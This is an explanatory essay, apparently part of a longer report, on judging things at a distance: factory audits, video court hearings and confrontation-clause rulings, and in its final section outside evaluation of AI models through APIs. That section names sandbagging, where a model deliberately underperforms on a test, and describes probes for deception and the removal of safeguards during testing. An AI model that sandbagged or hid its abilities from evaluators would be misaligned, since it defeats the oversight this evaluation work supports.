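| Xinjiang | Factories and the state, while frightened workers had reason to stay silent | Very little about coercion inside a particular factory | No finding on forced labour |

Biased sources were less of a problem in Syria because they were biased in opposite directions. When both sides handed over soil containing sarin, neither could easily dismiss the result. In Xinjiang, almost everyone an auditor could interview was under pressure to give the same answer, so more interviews would not have helped.

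Ukraine's reports are the easiest of the three to improve, because the United States can record a weapon's serial number before handing it over. If nobody records a missile before a donor country sends it, the missile can disappear without leaving a discrepancy for an inspector to find.

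## What video does to the outcome of hearings

A court that can't bring someone into the room can still question that person directly by video, so it needs a proxy less than an inspector does. But if the hearing goes badly, a defendant may go to jail and an immigrant may lose the right to stay in the country. Researchers have therefore studied whether people get worse outcomes by video, as well as whether judges can see less.

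### Judge, lawyer and client

American immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone. *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) describes the usual video hearing. The immigrant sits in a room at a detention centre and watches the court on a television. The judge, the government's lawyer, the interpreter and usually the immigrant's own lawyer are in the courtroom. Relatives can't sit with the immigrant, because detention centres don't admit the public to these rooms.

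A defendant who appears by video can't whisper to their lawyer, and the whole court can hear anything the two say over the link. Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency and Cost*, suggest giving the defendant a device that vibrates a receiver in the lawyer's pocket to signal that they want to talk on a private line. The lawyer would still have to interrupt the hearing to talk, and some hearings last only half a minute.

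In a video hearing, the judge sees only what the camera shows. According to GAO's *Immigration Courts* (2026), some judges find it easier to assess credibility in person, and one said it can be hard to make sure people on video are not reading from notes. In one hearing that GAO staff watched, the judge suspected an immigrant of doing this and stopped to ask. The immigrant, who controlled the camera as the inspected party does on a factory video tour, used it to show that there was no paper.

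Video also slows interpretation. In a courtroom, the interpreter can speak continuously into the immigrant's headphones. The immigration courts' current video software does not allow this, so everyone has to pause after each statement. Officials say this can double or triple the length of a hearing. About 2 million of the remote hearings in fiscal years 2022 to 2025 involved someone who did not speak English.

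### Bail in Cook County

The best-known evidence that video harms defendants comes from bail hearings in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Bail is money that a defendant must put up to stay out of jail before trial. On 1 June 1999 the county moved most felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television, with the defendant in a basement room of the court building. It kept live hearings for the most serious cases, mainly homicides and serious sexual assaults.

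Diamond and colleagues analysed 645,117 bail decisions from January 1991 to December 2007. They calculated the inflation-adjusted average bail for each month and compared the averages after June 1999 with a projection of the earlier trend. Average bail in the cases that moved to video jumped by about $21,000 in 1982 dollars, or 51%. It had been falling by about 0.66% a month before the change, and it hardly fell afterwards.

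The researchers also looked separately at six offences that moved to video.

| Offence | Rise in average bail |
|---|---|
| Armed robbery | 58% |
| Burglary of a non-residential building | 64% |
| Aggravated battery | 70% |
| Possession of a stolen vehicle | 78% |
| Unarmed robbery | 86% |
| Residential burglary | 90% |

The article gives the range as 54% to 90%, but the lowest figure it lists for a single offence is 58%. All six figures are above the overall average, so bail presumably rose less for other felonies, such as drug offences, which the researchers could not separate using the court's records.

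In the comparison group, the cases that kept live hearings, average bail rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant. This estimate is imprecise because the group made up less than 3% of felony cases. The published standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 31%, but even a 31% rise is well below 51%. The researchers also checked whether judges had begun setting high bail for people they would previously have refused bail. Refusals fell by only about one percentage point, too little to explain the jump.

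The study is good evidence that the new procedure raised bail, but the procedure involved more than a camera. The picture was black and white and sometimes flickered, and the contrast was so poor that dark-skinned defendants were particularly hard to see. Defendants had to look at a monitor instead of the camera, so they could seem to be avoiding eye contact with the judge. The lawyers in the courtroom could not see the picture at all.

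The hearings also lasted only about 30 seconds each, and the court dealt with 100 to 150 cases a day. An investigator from the public defender's office spent a few seconds with each defendant at the holding pen and wrote the basic facts on a chart. A lawyer who had never met the defendant then read the chart out in court. In an experiment by Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway, every defendant attended a bail review by video, and those randomly chosen to have a lawyer in the courtroom were more likely to get their bail reduced or to go free without paying. Poor legal help could therefore explain part of the harm in Cook County.

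Some of the rush in hearings began before video was introduced. In late 1998 the county moved Chicago's bail hearings from local branch courts, where a public defender might handle a dozen or so cases a day, to one central court. The study's models allow for only one break, in June 1999, so they don't estimate the effect of this earlier move. The move probably doesn't explain the whole jump, which came several months later. However, the comparison group can't separate the effect of poor video from the effect of rushed hearings, because judges may well have given more time to a murder case than to a burglary.

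The study grew out of a lawsuit that one of its authors, Locke Bowman, had brought against the video hearings. That is a reason to read it carefully, but the data came from the court's own files and the jump in bail is large. The county went back to live hearings in December 2008, days after the researchers disclosed their preliminary results. Checking whether bail then fell would have been a useful further test, but the study's data end a year earlier.

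### More deportations without harsher judges

Cook County's judges set bail in nearly every case, so the study could measure the judges' decisions but not whether defendants had stopped making requests. Eagly examined both in the immigration courts, using a national sample of 153,835 cases of detained adults that judges decided in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. About a quarter of the cases took place by video and the rest in person.

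People who appeared by video were more likely to be ordered deported than people who appeared in person. But when they applied to stay, judges granted their applications about as often. The difference in grant rates was not statistically significant after Eagly controlled for the judge, the person's nationality, the type of charge, the year and whether the person had a lawyer.

In a deportation case, the judge first decides whether the government's charges are valid. In 2007 to 2012, only about 2% of detained people's cases ended at that point. Everyone else faces deportation unless they apply for relief, such as asylum, which would let them stay, or for voluntary departure, which means leaving without a deportation order and avoiding some of the bars on returning. Only about a third of detained people applied for either.

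In the national sample, people on video applied for relief less often than those who appeared in person (7% compared with 10%) and were less likely to have a lawyer (15% compared with 18%). Eagly also analyzed the cities that made most use of both kinds of hearing. After she controlled for other differences between cases, people who appeared in person were 90% more likely to apply for relief, 35% more likely to have a lawyer and 6% more likely to apply only for voluntary departure.

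This raises deportations even if judges treat every applicant alike. Suppose 1,000 people have hearings in person and 1,000 by video, and 100 of the first group and 70 of the second apply for relief. If judges grant 40% of applications in both groups, 40 people from the first group can stay but only 28 from the second, a difference that would not show up in a comparison of the judges' decisions alone.

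Eagly has a fairly good answer to the obvious worry about selection, that people on video may have had weaker cases to begin with. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and whether a case went to video depended mostly on the detention centre's location and the courtroom's equipment. Nobody screened cases on their merits to send the weak ones to video. Judges also rarely moved cases off video, ordering an average of only 102 in-person hearings a year for detained people who would otherwise have appeared by video.

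Location could still matter in another way, because a detention centre too far from the court for daily transport may also be far from lawyers and relatives. Some of the people held there would then have gone without a lawyer even if a judge had visited. This probably explains part of the gap in legal representation, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap in applications, which remained after Eagly controlled for whether people had a lawyer.

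The finding about judges is weaker than it looks because it covers only people who applied. If video mainly discourages people with weak claims, the remaining applicants will have stronger cases on average, and a fair judge should grant a larger share of them. An equal grant rate would then mean that judges were somewhat harsher over video. If video discourages people with strong and weak claims alike, the equal rate would suggest that judges are no harsher over video than in person.

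Eagly's fieldwork makes the second possibility more likely but can't prove it. She watched hearings at 13 locations and conducted 49 interviews, mostly with lawyers and others who knew the courts well. Interviewees described people who did not understand their rights, thought the process was rigged or hardly recognized it as a court. A representative of the immigration judges' association said people saw the judge as "a big, disembodied head on the television". Judges also found it awkward to explain people's rights over a screen. This kind of confusion could stop someone with a good asylum claim as easily as someone without one.

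However, Eagly could not interview the detained people because immigration officials restricted contact with them. The reasons given for their disengagement therefore come from people who observed or represented them. Several lawyers did speak from their own experience, saying they had stopped requesting in-person hearings after a judge turned them down. Such requests fell from 1,227 in 2010 to 289 in 2012.

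### Views from inside the courts

The agency that runs the immigration courts has described video and in-person hearings as functionally equivalent. GAO's 2026 report is also fairly positive, but GAO reported people's experiences and did not analyse outcomes. Of its 12 interviews, six were with immigration judges, including supervisors, four were with the government's lawyers, and the other two were with members of the judges' association and with private lawyers who represent immigrants. GAO lists no interviews with immigrants who had been through a video hearing.

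The people GAO interviewed described advantages of video, such as letting a witness abroad answer questions instead of sending a written statement. In a Tacoma hearing that GAO observed, an immigrant in Alaska learned without traveling that the case belonged with a different judge. Seven of the 22 hearings GAO observed had technical problems, but all seven continued without significant delay. The sample was not representative, and the agency itself arranged some of the observations.

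Private lawyers also told GAO that video gives immigrants better access to lawyers, who can now take clients in other states. This claim and Eagly's may both be true, although they seem to conflict. An immigrant who isn't detained and lives in a state with few immigration lawyers can look for one elsewhere and meet them online. A detained immigrant first has to find and pay a lawyer from inside a detention centre, and video in the courtroom does little to help with that. From fiscal year 2022 to 2025, 73% of detained people's hearings were remote, compared with 32% for everyone else.

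In 2017 GAO recommended that the immigration courts use their data to study whether video affects outcomes, but they had not done so by July 2026. Officials said they had instead looked at appeals, and that fewer than 1% of those in 2019 and 2020 raised the use of video or telephone. Appeals are a poor test of the effect Eagly found, because a person who had no lawyer and never applied to stay is unlikely to file an appeal about the video link.

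### California's criminal courts in 2020

The pandemic let researchers study remote hearings on a much larger scale. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) compared about 800,000 arrests in 2020 according to whether the local court had a remote hearing policy at the time. California's 58 county courts adopted and dropped these policies on different dates. The courts usually cited the danger of infection in their orders, so they probably did not choose remote hearings to change the number of convictions.

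Defendants did not do worse overall under a remote hearing policy. The chance that an arrest led to a conviction within six months was 1.5 percentage points lower. It fell most for Black defendants, from 13.3% to 11.2%. People convicted of misdemeanours, the less serious crimes, were 2.1 points less likely to go to jail and more likely to receive probation or a fine. For felonies, sentences shifted slightly from prison to jail, which is generally for shorter terms, but this shift was only marginally significant.

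These results are difficult to interpret, partly because PPIC knew only which policy was in force on the day of the arrest, not which hearings took place by video. Some courts with a policy heard many cases in person, and at least one court without a formal policy held remote hearings. This mixing probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

The six-month limit is a more serious problem. A case that takes seven months counts as one without a conviction, so some of the missing convictions may have come later. About 55,000 cases that would normally have finished within six months were still unresolved at the end of 2020. PPIC's method accounts for statewide waves of infection and lasting differences between counties. But a local outbreak could have both led a court to adopt remote hearings and slowed its cases, and the method would not fully remove that effect.

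PPIC could not determine why outcomes changed. It surveyed all 58 courts about how they had used remote hearings, and 35 replied. It did not survey defendants, so the study can't show whether they understood the proceedings or felt able to speak. More than 97% of California's criminal cases end in a plea bargain, so the change may have come from negotiations between lawyers rather than from what judges saw on video.

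### Demeanour and sympathy

Judges who want witnesses in the room often say that they need to observe demeanour, such as eye contact and fidgeting, but people are very bad at detecting lies this way. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of many experiments found that people could tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Fidgeting and looking away are not reliable signs of lying, and police officers and other supposed experts do no better than anyone else. In one experiment, teaching people which signs were somewhat more reliable did not help either.

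If demeanour carries so little information, a judge loses little by seeing it on a screen. Experiments have found no clear difference in how accurately people detect lies when they see and hear a speaker and when they only hear one. The more promising clues are in what people say and how they say it, and a good video link transmits both. Honest mistakes are, if anything, harder to spot than lies, and there is no sign that being in the same room helps with those either. These findings are about judging people by watching them, but a judge can also compare testimony with documents and ask follow-up questions. That is probably a much better way to catch a liar, and it works over video.

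Video can still change whom a judge or jury believes. Diamond and colleagues cite studies in which mock jurors rated children who testified in person as more accurate, intelligent and honest than those who testified on closed-circuit television. Yet a 1998 experiment with child witnesses found that seeing them in person did not help people tell accurate testimony from mistaken testimony. The credibility advantage of appearing in person would be unfair if one side's witnesses were in the room and the other side's were on a screen.

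Defence lawyers also worry that a judge will feel less sympathy for a defendant who appears by video. The most rigorous evidence comes from experiments outside the courts that randomly assigned real cases to video or in-person meetings. Two such studies of telemedicine, from 2000 and 2006, found that doctors made equivalent decisions either way. In a 2001 study of job interviews, applicants on video received higher ratings than those interviewed in person. Laboratory results are more mixed. Doctors in one experiment were no more willing to choose a painful treatment for a patient on video than for one in person, but business students playing interviewers liked applicants less on video and were less likely to recommend them.

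The medical and job studies used random assignment, so they are more reliable than any of the court studies on the narrow question of whether a screen makes a decision-maker harsher. But there are only three of them, and none involved an opposing lawyer or a detained person. They also could not have detected the problem Eagly found, because a patient who has reached the doctor doesn't need to know which form to file to get treatment, whereas an immigrant who files nothing will usually lose.

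### What explains the different results

Neither the experiments nor Eagly's study found that video made decision-makers significantly harsher, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The main contrary result comes from Cook County, where hearings were rushed. First impressions probably matter more in such hearings than in a medical consultation or a full asylum hearing.

Another study, of asylum hearings in 2004 and 2005, found that people who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to win asylum as those on video. It is unclear how the courts chose cases for video, so much of the gap may come from existing differences between the two groups. This objection is weaker for the Cook County study, because the county moved almost all felony hearings to video on the same day.

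Better technology should remove some of the harm. A modern camera built into the screen would solve the eye-contact problem in Cook County, and a colour picture would make dark-skinned defendants easier to see. Neither change would let a lawyer whisper to a client or bring relatives into the room. Eagly's cases date from more than a decade after Cook County installed its equipment, and people on video were still less likely to apply to stay in the country.

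Studies of criminal courts conflict. In California, remote hearing policies were associated with fewer convictions within six months and fewer jail sentences for misdemeanours. An evaluation of a British pilot of "virtual courts" found high rates of guilty pleas and a greater likelihood of custodial sentences. Delay might explain why California had fewer convictions, and neither study assigned cases at random. There is no good basis for preferring one result over the other, and video may have different effects in different systems.

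A court could resolve much of this by randomly assigning one type of case, such as evictions or bail hearings, to video or in-person hearings. If it randomized only cases that had already reached a contested hearing, it would learn whether judges decide differently over video, but it would miss everyone who had given up earlier. To detect the effect that Eagly found, it would have to randomize before the first hearing and then record who found a lawyer, who applied for anything, who pleaded guilty and how every case ended.

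## The right to be present, and when it yields

People could reasonably object to video hearings even if a randomized trial showed that they lead to the same decisions as hearings in person. Decisions seem to have been the same in one American programme. Over a five-year period before 2011, the rates at which judges granted veterans' benefits claims by video and in person stayed within 1% of each other, according to figures cited in *The Impact of Video Proceedings on Fairness and Access to Justice* (Bannon and Adelstein, 2020), a review for the Brennan Center for Justice. But a veteran who correctly lost his case would still have a complaint about his treatment if he could barely follow the questions or speak privately to his representative during the hearing.

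### What a hearing owes the parties

People with a stake in a decision should be able to understand the hearing and respond to what others say. Florida let courts hold children's detention hearings remotely from 1999 until 2001, when the state's Supreme Court repealed the rule. The court observed that after "far too many hearings" the child had to ask the public defender whether he or she was going home. Even if every one of those detention decisions was right, the children took no real part in them.

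Parties also need confidential advice, since a lawyer who can't talk privately with a client may never learn a fact that would win the case. In a 2010 survey by the National Center for State Courts, 37% of the courts that used video had not arranged a way for lawyers and clients in separate places to talk privately.

Equal treatment is harder to check, because a technical choice can unintentionally favour one side. In experiments with videotaped confessions, people were more likely to think a confession was voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect. A hearing with the prosecutor beside the judge and the defendant on a monitor could have a similar bias.

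Public hearings let outsiders see whether a judge behaves properly. American courts must meet a high standard before they exclude the public from any stage of a criminal trial, according to an opinion published with *Smith v. Titus*. In that case, the US Supreme Court declined to review a trial whose judge had cleared the courtroom before an important ruling on evidence. A remote hearing held over a private link excludes the public, but a public video stream could admit more people than a courtroom holds.

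Consent can make up for some of these losses. A tenant who chooses a video hearing to avoid missing a day's work has little reason to object to it, but a detained person who agrees to one because waiting for an in-person hearing would mean another two months in jail has not had much of a choice. US immigration law allows video hearings without the immigrant's consent.

Evidence about what the parties themselves think is limited. The British advocacy group Transform Justice surveyed lawyers, magistrates, probation officers and other officials. Bannon and Adelstein report that 58% thought video harmed defendants' ability to take part in hearings, and 72% thought it harmed their ability to communicate with practitioners and judges. Respondents were most worried about children, people without lawyers and people who spoke little English. These are informed opinions, but practitioners may miss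 confusion that a defendant hides, or undervalue a defendant's relief at avoiding a day in a prison van. Eagly's account of how detained immigrants saw their video hearings is also mostly second-hand. Courts could get better evidence by asking the parties before they learn the result, since people who have just lost probably think less of any procedure.

### Facing a witness in an American criminal trial

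The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Coy v. Iowa* (1988), two children testified from behind a screen that hid the defendant from them. Iowa law presumed that such witnesses would suffer trauma, but nobody had found that these two would. The Supreme Court held that the screen violated the defendant's right to confront them, but left open whether the right could have exceptions.

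The Supreme Court recognized an exception two years later, in *Maryland v. Craig* (1990). Sandra Craig owned a kindergarten, and prosecutors accused her of abusing a six-year-old girl who went there. The girl and three other children testified in a separate room with the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, while Craig, the judge and the jury watched on a monitor. Craig could speak to her lawyer electronically, but the children could not see her.

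By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a court may dispense with a face-to-face meeting only if this is necessary to further an important public policy and the testimony is otherwise reliable. Maryland's procedure met the reliability requirement because the children testified under oath, the defence cross-examined them and the jury could watch them. To establish necessity, the trial judge must hear evidence about the particular child and find that the child needs the protection, that the defendant's presence would cause the trauma, and that the distress would go beyond nervousness or reluctance. A child who is afraid of courtrooms in general does not qualify, because the child could testify in a friendlier room with the defendant there.

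The majority argued that the right had never been absolute. Courts had long admitted some statements from people who never testify, such as a dying victim's accusation, and a literal reading would exclude nearly all of them. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the Constitution guarantees a face-to-face meeting, so judges may not set it aside for a policy they consider important. His reading of the text is simpler, but it would sometimes leave a court with no usable testimony from a terrified child.

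Research on lie detection shows that jurors learn little about honesty from watching a witness's demeanour, which weakens part of the majority's reasoning. The older argument, that people find it harder to lie about someone to that person's face, concerns how witnesses behave and could be true even if no juror can spot a liar. The Court supported that argument with earlier cases and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone rather than experiments.

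In November 2025, in *Pitts v. Mississippi*, the Court applied the same rule to a law that left judges no choice. Mississippi gave every child witness a right to a screen, and a four-year-old girl testified from behind one against her father, Jeffrey Pitts. The prosecutor told the judge that the girl's guardian expected her to have difficulty facing him, but argued that the state didn't have to prove this. The Court reversed the state court's decision upholding the use of the screen. It said that the mandatory rule made the problem worse, because judges would never have to ask whether a particular child needed a screen.

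A hypothetical example shows why a general policy isn't enough. Suppose 60 of every 100 young witnesses could not testify in front of the person they accuse. A legislature could fairly call the problem common, but a law that put all 100 behind screens would take the right from 40 defendants whose accusers could have testified without one. Judges deciding case by case will sometimes misjudge a child, but a hearing at least lets the defendant challenge the claim that the child needs a screen.

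The Supreme Court's ruling did not automatically give Pitts a new trial. Mississippi could still argue that the error was harmless, but it would have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the screen did not contribute to the verdict.

### When the witness can see the defendant

The children in *Craig* could not see the defendant, but two-way video lets a witness do so. American courts disagree about whether this difference justifies a looser test.

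In *United States v. Gigante* (1999), the federal appeals court in New York allowed a witness to testify by two-way video because the circumstances were exceptional and it served the interests of justice. The witness, a former mobster in a witness protection programme, was dying of cancer, and the defendant, an accused mobster, was too ill to travel to him.

Judge Cox (2006), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, rejected that looser standard in *United States v. Yates*. Two witnesses in Australia were willing to testify by video against the operators of an internet pharmacy but refused to travel, and the American government could not compel them. The trial judge allowed video because the evidence was crucial and the government wanted to resolve the case quickly. The appeals court ordered a new trial. It held that confronting a witness by video is not equivalent to doing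 so in person, so *Craig*'s necessity test also applies to two-way video.

That seems right on these facts, since prosecutors nearly always want important evidence and a quick result. The government could also have taken a deposition in Australia that the defendants could have attended. The video hearing went badly. The trial moved to the prosecutors' office because the courtroom lacked the equipment, and one of the witnesses could not say whether he recognized a defendant's face on his screen.

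In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to send Congress a proposed rule allowing two-way video testimony in federal criminal trials. Justice Scalia explained that the proposal did not require a finding of necessity in each case. In 2010 Justice Sotomayor wrote that *Craig* did not obviously answer the question of two-way video. An Alabama Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw still described the courts as split and listed three federal appeals courts and Iowa's Supreme Court among those that did not accept two-way video as full confrontation.

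The New York court's looser test mattered again during the pandemic. In 2021 a trial judge let an investor in Seoul and a currency company employee in Hong Kong testify by video against John Won. The investor was caring for his 77-year-old mother. The employee feared losing his job and faced a 21-day quarantine on his return, which SCOTUSblog reported would be at his own expense. The court used large screens, and Won and the witnesses could see each other. The jury convicted Won of fraud. Prelogar, Argentieri and Mundell defended the procedure for the government in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* as a limited response to an emergency, and argued that the other evidence was strong enough to make any error harmless.

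In February 2026 the Montana Supreme Court held, in *State v. Johnson*, that a combination of circumstances justified letting Eugene Maw testify by two-way video. Maw had found a stranger, Stephen Johnson, hiding in his garage after a car crash. Johnson then missed several court dates, and during a delay of about 18 months Maw moved some 450 miles away. Maw was 86, was looking after two young children, and went with his wife to dialysis three times a week. The court also ruled that prosecutors need not show that a video witness is unavailable to testify in person, or that they made a good-faith effort to bring him to court.

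Maw's family duties are a much better reason than the court's other one, the policy of holding Johnson accountable, which would apply in any prosecution. The findings may still be weak, because the opinion describes a motion and oral argument about Maw's circumstances but no testimony or sworn statement. The US Supreme Court had insisted on evidence in *Pitts* three months earlier.

In *Johnson v. Montana* (2026), Johnson asked the US Supreme Court what standard should govern two-way video, according to SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on May 11, 2026*. The Court declined to hear the case on 13 October. Declining a case doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, so the disagreement among the lower courts remains.

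### When the accused is on the screen

The European Court of Human Rights considered a different situation in *Marcello Viola v. Italy* (2006), where a man held under a strict prison regime for Mafia offences attended his appeal hearings by video from prison. The court held that this does not in itself breach the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the state must have a legitimate aim and the defendant must be able to participate effectively. It found no violation in Viola's case. Italy could point to the danger of moving such prisoners, the protection of witnesses and victims, and the need to avoid delay. Viola could see and hear the courtroom, his lawyer was entitled to be with him or send a substitute, and they could speak confidentially.

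*Sakhnovskiy v. Russia* (2010) reached the opposite result because the defendant had so little contact with his lawyer. He was in Novosibirsk, about 3,000 kilometres from the court in Moscow. He met his new state-appointed lawyer over a video link that the state had installed and operated, and they had 15 minutes to talk before the hearing. The European court accepted that bringing him to Moscow would have been difficult. But the authorities could have arranged an earlier telephone call or appointed a lawyer in Novosibirsk who could visit him, so the distance did not excuse the poor preparation.

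The European test puts less weight than the American one on whether video was strictly necessary, and more on what the defendant could do during the hearing. This is partly because the defendants in these cases were appealing, not facing an accuser for the first time.

Some hearings require even less of the person appearing by video. Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, first appeared before the International Criminal Court in The Hague on 14 March 2025, on allegations of murder as a crime against humanity. He appeared by video from the court's detention centre because, the presiding judge explained, he had had a long journey. His lawyer argued from the courtroom that he was too unwell to contribute properly, but the judge replied that the court's doctor had found him mentally aware and fit. The judges confirmed his identity, checked that he knew the allegations and his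 rights, and set a date for the next stage. There was no witness for him to confront. The main risk was that he might not understand the proceedings or might need his lawyer's help, so a private conversation with his lawyer beforehand matters more than being in the courtroom.

### When a party objects

Parties to an arbitration agree to have a private tribunal decide their dispute, but they may not have agreed to a video hearing. In July 2020 Austria's Supreme Court ruled on a case in which arbitrators in Vienna had held a hearing by video over one side's objection. That side tried to have the arbitrators removed, complaining that the hearing began at six in the morning in Los Angeles and that witnesses might use hidden notes or get help from someone off camera.

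The court refused to remove the arbitrators. It reasoned that an early start was less of a burden than a flight to Vienna, which the parties had accepted they might have to take when they chose to arbitrate there. Witnesses can also be coached before an in-person hearing, and on video the arbitrators can have a witness look straight into the camera and keep both hands in view. The court added that video can protect the right to be heard when the case would otherwise stall. But it was deciding whether the arbitrators had treated a party so unfairly that they had to be removed, so the ruling does not mean that every video hearing held over an objection is fair.

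### Three hard cases

These rulings set different thresholds, but similar conditions recur. The court should have a case-specific reason for using video and no reasonable way to avoid the restriction. The party must be able to follow, respond and talk privately with a lawyer. Beyond these conditions, a court should give both sides comparable conditions, provide public access, and be ready to stop if the link fails. In a 2017 GAO study, judges in three of six immigration courts described changing their view of someone's credibility after a later hearing in person. Bannon and Adelstein recount that one of these judges had been about to refuse asylum because of poor sound, but granted it once he could understand the applicant.

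A pandemic backlog is a good reason to hold scheduling meetings and uncontested hearings by video, particularly when both sides agree, because this frees safe courtrooms for contested trials. It is a weak reason to have a prosecution witness testify by video, because it has no bearing on whether that witness can attend in person. The Montana Supreme Court made this distinction during COVID-19. It allowed a witness in Greece to testify by video after the trial judge made findings about flight times, layovers and health warnings, but it consistently held that saving the court time or money was not enough by itself. The travel restriction was neutral, and the justification for video should end when safe travel resumes, even if the backlog remains.

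The judge has to find out what a frightened witness fears. If the witness fears the defendant, a screen or a separate room may help, although American courts need the same case-specific finding for either. If the witness fears the public gallery, the defendant can stay in the room and the court should consider a narrow limit on publicity instead. Testifying by video may also make a child seem less credible to jurors. In one simulated trial, mock jurors were less likely to vote to convict when the child testified over closed-circuit television, though the difference in verdicts was no longer significant after they deliberated.

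A party who stays away on purpose has the weakest claim to stop the proceedings. American judges can already remove a defendant who disrupts a trial, and it would be odd to give more protection to one who disrupts it by not turning up. The court should still give notice, offer a workable way to take part, and check that the person is refusing to attend rather than too ill or poor to travel. The penalty should match the harm. Johnson's missed court dates helped to explain why Maw had moved away by the time of the trial, so it was fair to count them against him when deciding how Maw would testify. They would not have justified having a witness who still lived in town testify by video.

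## Testing an AI model over a remote connection

Outside evaluators usually test an AI model by sending it inputs over the internet and reading its outputs. They connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software use a model running on the developer's servers. How much they can conclude depends on what else the developer lets them see or change, and on who set up the test.

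### From the agreement to the report

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The evaluator and the developer first agree on the scope of the test, the length of access, confidentiality and who may publish the results. A developer may want an outsider to check its tests or to design different ones, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Only rerunning the developer's tests could repeat a flaw in their design, so the evaluator in this example writes a new test.

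The developer then issues credentials, typically a secret key that the evaluator's software sends with each query. Tlaie and Farrell list some ordinary ways to expose a key, such as storing it in an unsecured repository or posting it publicly by accident. Automatic expiry limits the damage if a key is exposed.

Before a release, the final version of a model may not exist yet, so developers often supply an earlier snapshot for testing. OpenAI gave evaluators both early snapshots and the final candidates for GPT-5, according to a late-2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. If a snapshot fails the network test and the developer then trains it further, the result may not apply to the model that customers get. The evaluator should record which version was tested and repeat the most important tests on the final one.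 Neither step proves that the developer really supplied the final version.

The evaluator also needs a test environment, in this case a practice network of several machines with planted weaknesses and a secret file on one of them. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the network and returns the results, and a better scaffold can greatly improve the same model's performance. The evaluator runs the test many times because a model's outputs vary between attempts.

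Each run leaves a transcript of the model's outputs and the network's replies. Evaluators have good reason to keep transcripts from the developer, which could use them to train the model on the test. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission.

During the analysis, the evaluator reads the failed runs to find out why they failed. The model may have refused or run out of time, or the practice machine may have crashed, and none of these shows that the model lacked the ability. The evaluator also needs to check successful runs, because the model may have seen the solution in its training data.

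The developer usually reviews a draft of the report. It may correct mistakes and ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. It could also use the review to soften an unwelcome finding. A sensible agreement would list in advance what the developer may remove and let the evaluator tell readers that something is missing.

### What each level of access can show

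Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access, AL1, AL2 and AL3, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They defined these levels partly because the EU code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it. The table below adds an ordinary customer account for comparison, and its questions refer to the network test.

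| Access | What the evaluator can do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Query the released model with its safeguards on | Can an ordinary user get the model to carry out the attack? |
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model before release, read its written reasoning, switch off filters and use versions without safety training | Can the model do it when no safeguard stops it? |
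| AL2 (grey-box) | Also retrain the model on chosen examples and see how likely it was to produce each output | Could someone who retrains the model get it to do it, and how close is it already? |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also examine and change the model's internal signals | Is the model holding back an ability or reacting to the test? |

An evaluator with a customer account might make 50 requests and have them all refused. This is some evidence that the safeguards work against those requests, but it gives almost no information about what the model could do without them. A criminal who got round the safeguards could use capabilities that the evaluation had not tested.

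At AL1, the evaluator can remove the safeguards. Some are filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Others come from training the model to refuse, so the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version that never had this training. The evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the model still fails all 50 attempts, its reasoning might show that it found the weak machine each time but used the wrong format for a command. The evaluator could then fix the scaffold and try again.

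AL2 allows fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples the evaluator has chosen. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses. But a model that succeeds after training on thousands of worked attacks may have learned the skill from those examples. The result is most relevant if customers can fine-tune the model themselves or if someone might steal it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access whenever users have it.

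At AL2 the evaluator can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. Suppose the attack depends on one command that the model picks 2% of the time. The command would have a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 attempts (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), but the log-probabilities would show the 2% directly. Log-probabilities work well for a single short command but less well for a long attack that could succeed in many different ways.

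AL3 gives an evaluator access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The evaluator can train a small program called a probe to recognize patterns in them, such as one that accompanies deception. This could help detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The evaluator can also alter the activations to see whether a missing ability appears.

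The case for AL3 still depends partly on a prediction that white-box methods will work on closed commercial models. Charnock and colleagues report that these methods have proved most useful on models whose weights anyone can download, and that outside evaluators had not yet tried them on closed commercial models. The methods seem likely to work there too, since closed models are the same kind of software, but outsiders have no track record of using them on closed models under a deadline.

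### Why a failed attack proves little

If the model breaks into the practice network even once, that shows it has the ability, provided the evaluator has ruled out a leaked solution. This is true at any level of access. A failure is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt, a poor scaffold or too few attempts.

In this invented example, the evaluator initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the model has the ability, and assumes that a model without it never passes. The middle column below gives the chance that testing at each level would reveal the ability if the model had it.

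| Access | Chance of revealing the ability | Estimate after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | 10% | 38% |
| AL1 | 50% | 25% |
| AL2 | 80% | 12% |
| AL3 | 90% | 6% |

If the model fails when tested through a customer account, the estimate hardly changes. At AL1, the evaluator should still give the model a one in four chance of being able to carry out the attack. A report that states only that the model failed would be the same for all four rows.

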